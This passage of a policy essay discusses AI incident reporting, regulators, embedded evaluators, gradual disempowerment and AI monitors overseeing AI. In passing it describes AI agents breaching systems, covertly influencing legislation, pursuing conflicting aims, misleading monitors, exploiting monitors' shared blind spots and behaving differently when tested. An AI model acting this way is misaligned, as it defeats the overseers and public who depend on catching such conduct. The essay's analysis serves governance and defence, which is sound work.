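| New York, from January 2027 | 72 hours |
| Ortega's proposal for the United States | 24 hours |
| Australia | Not yet decided |

The definition of an incident matters more than the deadline. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) found in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* that EU and California law usually require a report only after somebody has suffered harm. Aviation regulators also investigate near misses, and countries must tell the World Health Organization about even a single case of smallpox. The Medicare agent harmed no patient, so a rule that covers only injuries would not have required a report.

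Gomez and colleagues wrote their own criteria and applied them to ten AI incidents. Five qualified for international escalation, two for a lower-level alert, and three for no action. An incident in which an agent pursued aims that conflicted with its instructions qualified only for the alert. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that the criteria work best for a sudden event with an identifiable cause. The criteria work badly for what the researchers call "standing conditions", in which small harms continue across a large population and no single day stands out.

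The campaign against the bill is ongoing and consists of thousands of lawful conversations, trades and payments, none of which anyone would report. Gomez and colleagues suggest borrowing a method from banks, which expect a certain amount of fraud and investigate when losses rise above a set level. A government could track how much political spending comes from companies whose AI agents control payments, and investigate any sudden rise. It would need several years of figures to know what was normal, and nobody is collecting them. If an AI increased its spending slowly, the increase could also become part of the baseline.

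Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes requiring companies to write down, before releasing an advanced model, why they believe it is no threat to national security. Anything that later weakened one of those reasons would count as an incident, whether or not it hurt anyone. A government agency could then examine the model and require every company with a similar weakness to fix it. Ortega modelled the scheme on American rules for aviation, nuclear power and dangerous biological research.

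This would catch near misses, which a list of injuries would leave out. However, Ortega designed it for models that the public can use, while the Medicare agent was an internal test system. He says companies could in principle write similar cases for internal models, and after 2026 this looks more urgent than the original proposal. His scheme also depends on the company discovering the incident. In the bill case, the company would have to recognise that a consultancy's invoice was evidence about its trading software.

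### Looking inside the companies

Governments can reduce this dependence by inspecting AI models themselves. Since August 2026 the EU's AI Office has been able to demand documents from the developers of general-purpose models, run its own tests, and ask for access to a model's source code. The Commission can order a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market, and can fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

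These are serious powers, and the EU's code lists harmful manipulation of people among the risks that developers have to manage. But the AI Office has to know what to ask for, and it has little more than a hundred people to make the requests. The act also mainly covers models that companies place on the European market, so systems used only in a developer's own tests may fall outside it. And it puts most of these duties on the developer of a general model, whereas in the bill case the investment firm that runs the model holds the relevant records.

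Embedded evaluators would get closer to the records. These outsiders work inside an AI company for weeks or months, with access to internal models, logs and staff. METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic were an early example, and Amodei has called for such arrangements across the industry. An evaluator present in June might have asked that same week why an agent was writing files to an Australian server. Evaluators can also hear from worried employees, who have few other safe ways to speak. Winter and Bullock note that California's new law protects only employees responsible for managing catastrophic risks.

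Evaluators who enter a company by invitation are in a weaker position than those with a legal right to be there. The company can choose them and end their visit, which gives it some influence over what they publish, and evaluators who hope to return have a reason to be tactful. A law could give them fixed terms and a duty to report to a regulator.

Evaluators would still have more records than they could read. OpenAI found the Medicare breach in a review that covered billions of runs. If reading the log of one run took a minute, reading a billion logs would take about 9,500 people working full time for a year. Evaluators therefore have to rely on software to choose what they read, and in practice much of that software is AI, often supplied by the company they are evaluating.

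### Independence

A government lacks independence when acting against an AI, or against the company behind it, would cost officials something they can't easily replace. At the extreme this becomes capture, in which an institution comes to serve the party it is meant to restrain. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues set out the most general version of the worry in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Their argument needs no scheming AI:

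1. Institutions serve people partly because people vote, complain and take their money elsewhere. They also do so because they need people. Firms need workers, and states need taxpayers, soldiers, officials and a population that cooperates.
2. AI can gradually take over much of this work at lower cost.
3. Institutions that no longer need people have less reason to serve them, even if every law and election stays in place.
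4. The effects reinforce one another. Companies that earn their money from AI use it to influence laws and culture, and the new laws and habits make it easier to replace more people.

The US federal government still depends on its workers for most of its revenue. In 2024 individual income taxes supplied about half, payroll taxes on wages another third, and corporate taxes about a tenth. If wages shrank while AI profits grew, the Treasury would come to rely on a few companies instead of some 150 million workers, and those companies could threaten to move abroad.

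Some oil states offer a precedent, because rulers who can pay for the army and the police with oil revenue have less need to bargain with taxpayers. But Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and has remained one. That suggests good institutions can survive a change in their source of funding, at least in a small country.

Pensioners are another difficulty for the argument. They do little paid work, yet governments spend enormous sums on them because they vote. A defender can answer that pensioners have always lived in societies that needed their children's labour, so nobody knows how long their influence would last if that labour were not needed. Both sides are extrapolating, since no economy has yet stopped needing human workers.

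Critics can also point out that AI could strengthen ordinary people. If every citizen had a capable, loyal assistant, they could follow legislation and organise far better than they do now. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that loyal assistants would be enough, because competition rewards whoever hands over more decisions to AI. A firm that keeps slow human managers loses business to one that replaces them, and a country may face the same pressure from its rivals.

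The law professors Woodrow Hartzog and Jessica Silbey argue in *How AI Destroys Institutions* that AI damages institutions from within by eroding expertise, cutting short decision-making and isolating people from one another. A court or newspaper works because its members learn from colleagues, give reasons and can object. If junior officials have an AI draft every assessment, in ten years there may be no senior official who knows how to judge one. The claim that such effects follow from the way AI systems work seems too strong, since those officials could instead write their own drafts and use the AI to check them. But it is a fair warning about offices that adopt AI mainly to save time.

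### Money, investment and tools

Companies already spend heavily on politics. Leading the Future, a group of political committees backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it had raised $125 million in 2025 for candidates who favour lighter regulation. Meta prepared to spend about $65 million on state elections. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million, twice CAISI's yearly budget, to a group that supports stronger AI rules.

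The companies therefore disagree with one another, and they can lose despite their spending, as they did in the local votes on data centres in November. Money probably has more effect on questions few voters follow, such as how a reporting law defines an incident.

Governments also want these companies to invest in their countries. Australia's review advised the government both to attract AI data centres and to regulate the firms that would own them. HeadTopics' *Australia AI Security Review Mandates Incident Reporting and Local Datacenters* observes that threatening to imprison executives could put those investments at risk. The government is nevertheless considering a new offence for companies that fail to prevent their AI from doing serious harm, and plans a regulator that can impose penalties and test models itself, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards*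 (2026). Enforcing such rules against a company that is building a data centre in a marginal seat will be harder than proposing them.

Dependence on AI tools is less visible. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered US federal agencies a year's use of their systems for $1. A department that has rebuilt its work around an AI assistant will find it hard to switch the assistant off, even for a good reason. If inspectors wanted to suspend a model that half the civil service used, other ministries would be the first to object.

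Governments can fund a regulator through a compulsory levy, so that it doesn't depend on a minister's goodwill, and can bar its staff from joining the companies it regulates for some years after they leave. Departments can buy AI from several suppliers and practise working without any one of them. Winter and Bullock suggest letting governments use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders, which would limit what officials could do with the technology. Politicians whose own independence is in doubt would have to pass all of these measures, so they are easier to pass before that dependence grows. The measures also target pressure from companies, whereas an AI could influence a minister through sincere economists and worried voters, without offering a donation that the minister could refuse.

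### Using AI to oversee AI

The usual reply to most of these problems is that governments will have AI too. This would help a great deal with speed and staff. AI monitors could read a billion logs and raise an alarm within minutes, and a regulator with 100 employees could do the work of thousands. OpenAI's real-time alarm shows that automatic monitoring can shorten a delay from months to days, at least when the company owns the monitor and the agent isn't trying to evade it.

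Much protection doesn't require advanced AI. iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI* reports that Australia told its agencies to deal with neglected fundamentals first. The Medicare agent got in through a flaw in an old website, which ordinary maintenance might have removed. But maintenance doesn't protect a parliament from persuasion, so AI oversight matters more in the bill case than in a break-in.

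An overseeing AI also needs access to whatever it oversees, which makes it a new target. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) warns that poorly governed AI can open new routes for attack when it has too much access, relies on untrusted inputs, or acts automatically without safeguards. If a monitor reads the messages of a capable AI, that AI could try to write messages that mislead the monitor, or even that the monitor treats as instructions.

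Adding monitors helps only if they miss different actions. Suppose each of two monitors misses 10% of harmful actions. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 1% of harmful actions get past both. If they are copies of one model and miss the same actions, 10% still get through. An AI that studied its monitors would look for the actions they all miss. A few companies build most of the capable models, often from similar data and with similar methods, so two monitors with different brand names may be less independent than they seem.

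Officials can check a monitor by carefully reading a random sample of the logs it passed as harmless. If they read 1,000 and find nothing wrong, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 3 in 1,000 of the logs it passed are harmful. That is reassuring when harm comes from many small errors, but a secret campaign might need only a few hundred harmful logs, and if the monitor has passed a billion, up to three million could remain. Officials could also plant fake misconduct to test whether the monitor reports it, provided the monitor can't distinguish it from real misconduct.

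The main worry is that a capable AI may be able to tell when it is being tested. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six cases of AI governance, from software that advises judges on sentencing to the voluntary promises of the leading AI companies. The sentencing software is secret for commercial reasons, so forcing the company to publish its method would largely solve that problem. Publication doesn't help in the same way with the most advanced models, because some of them detect that they are being tested and behave differently. Officials who use such a model for oversight rely on a system whose good behaviour they can't independently confirm. Rost was the only person to rate the six cases, and says they can't show whether capability or merely weak institutions caused the differences between them.

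How far governments can trust an overseeing AI depends on how capable it has to be. Against an AI only somewhat better than human experts, governments could use weaker systems that engineers understand fairly well, and have people check the alarms. These systems wouldn't need to match the AI's planning, since noticing an unexplained payment is easier than designing the campaign it pays for. The overseer might have to be about as capable as its target if nobody can follow what the target is doing. Officials would then have to decide whether to believe the overseer's explanation without being able to check its reasoning themselves.

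This would be a problem for the inspectors the bill would create. If they needed a second AI to judge an operator's explanation and couldn't explain how it had reached its verdict, the bill would allow them to switch off the AI they were relying on.
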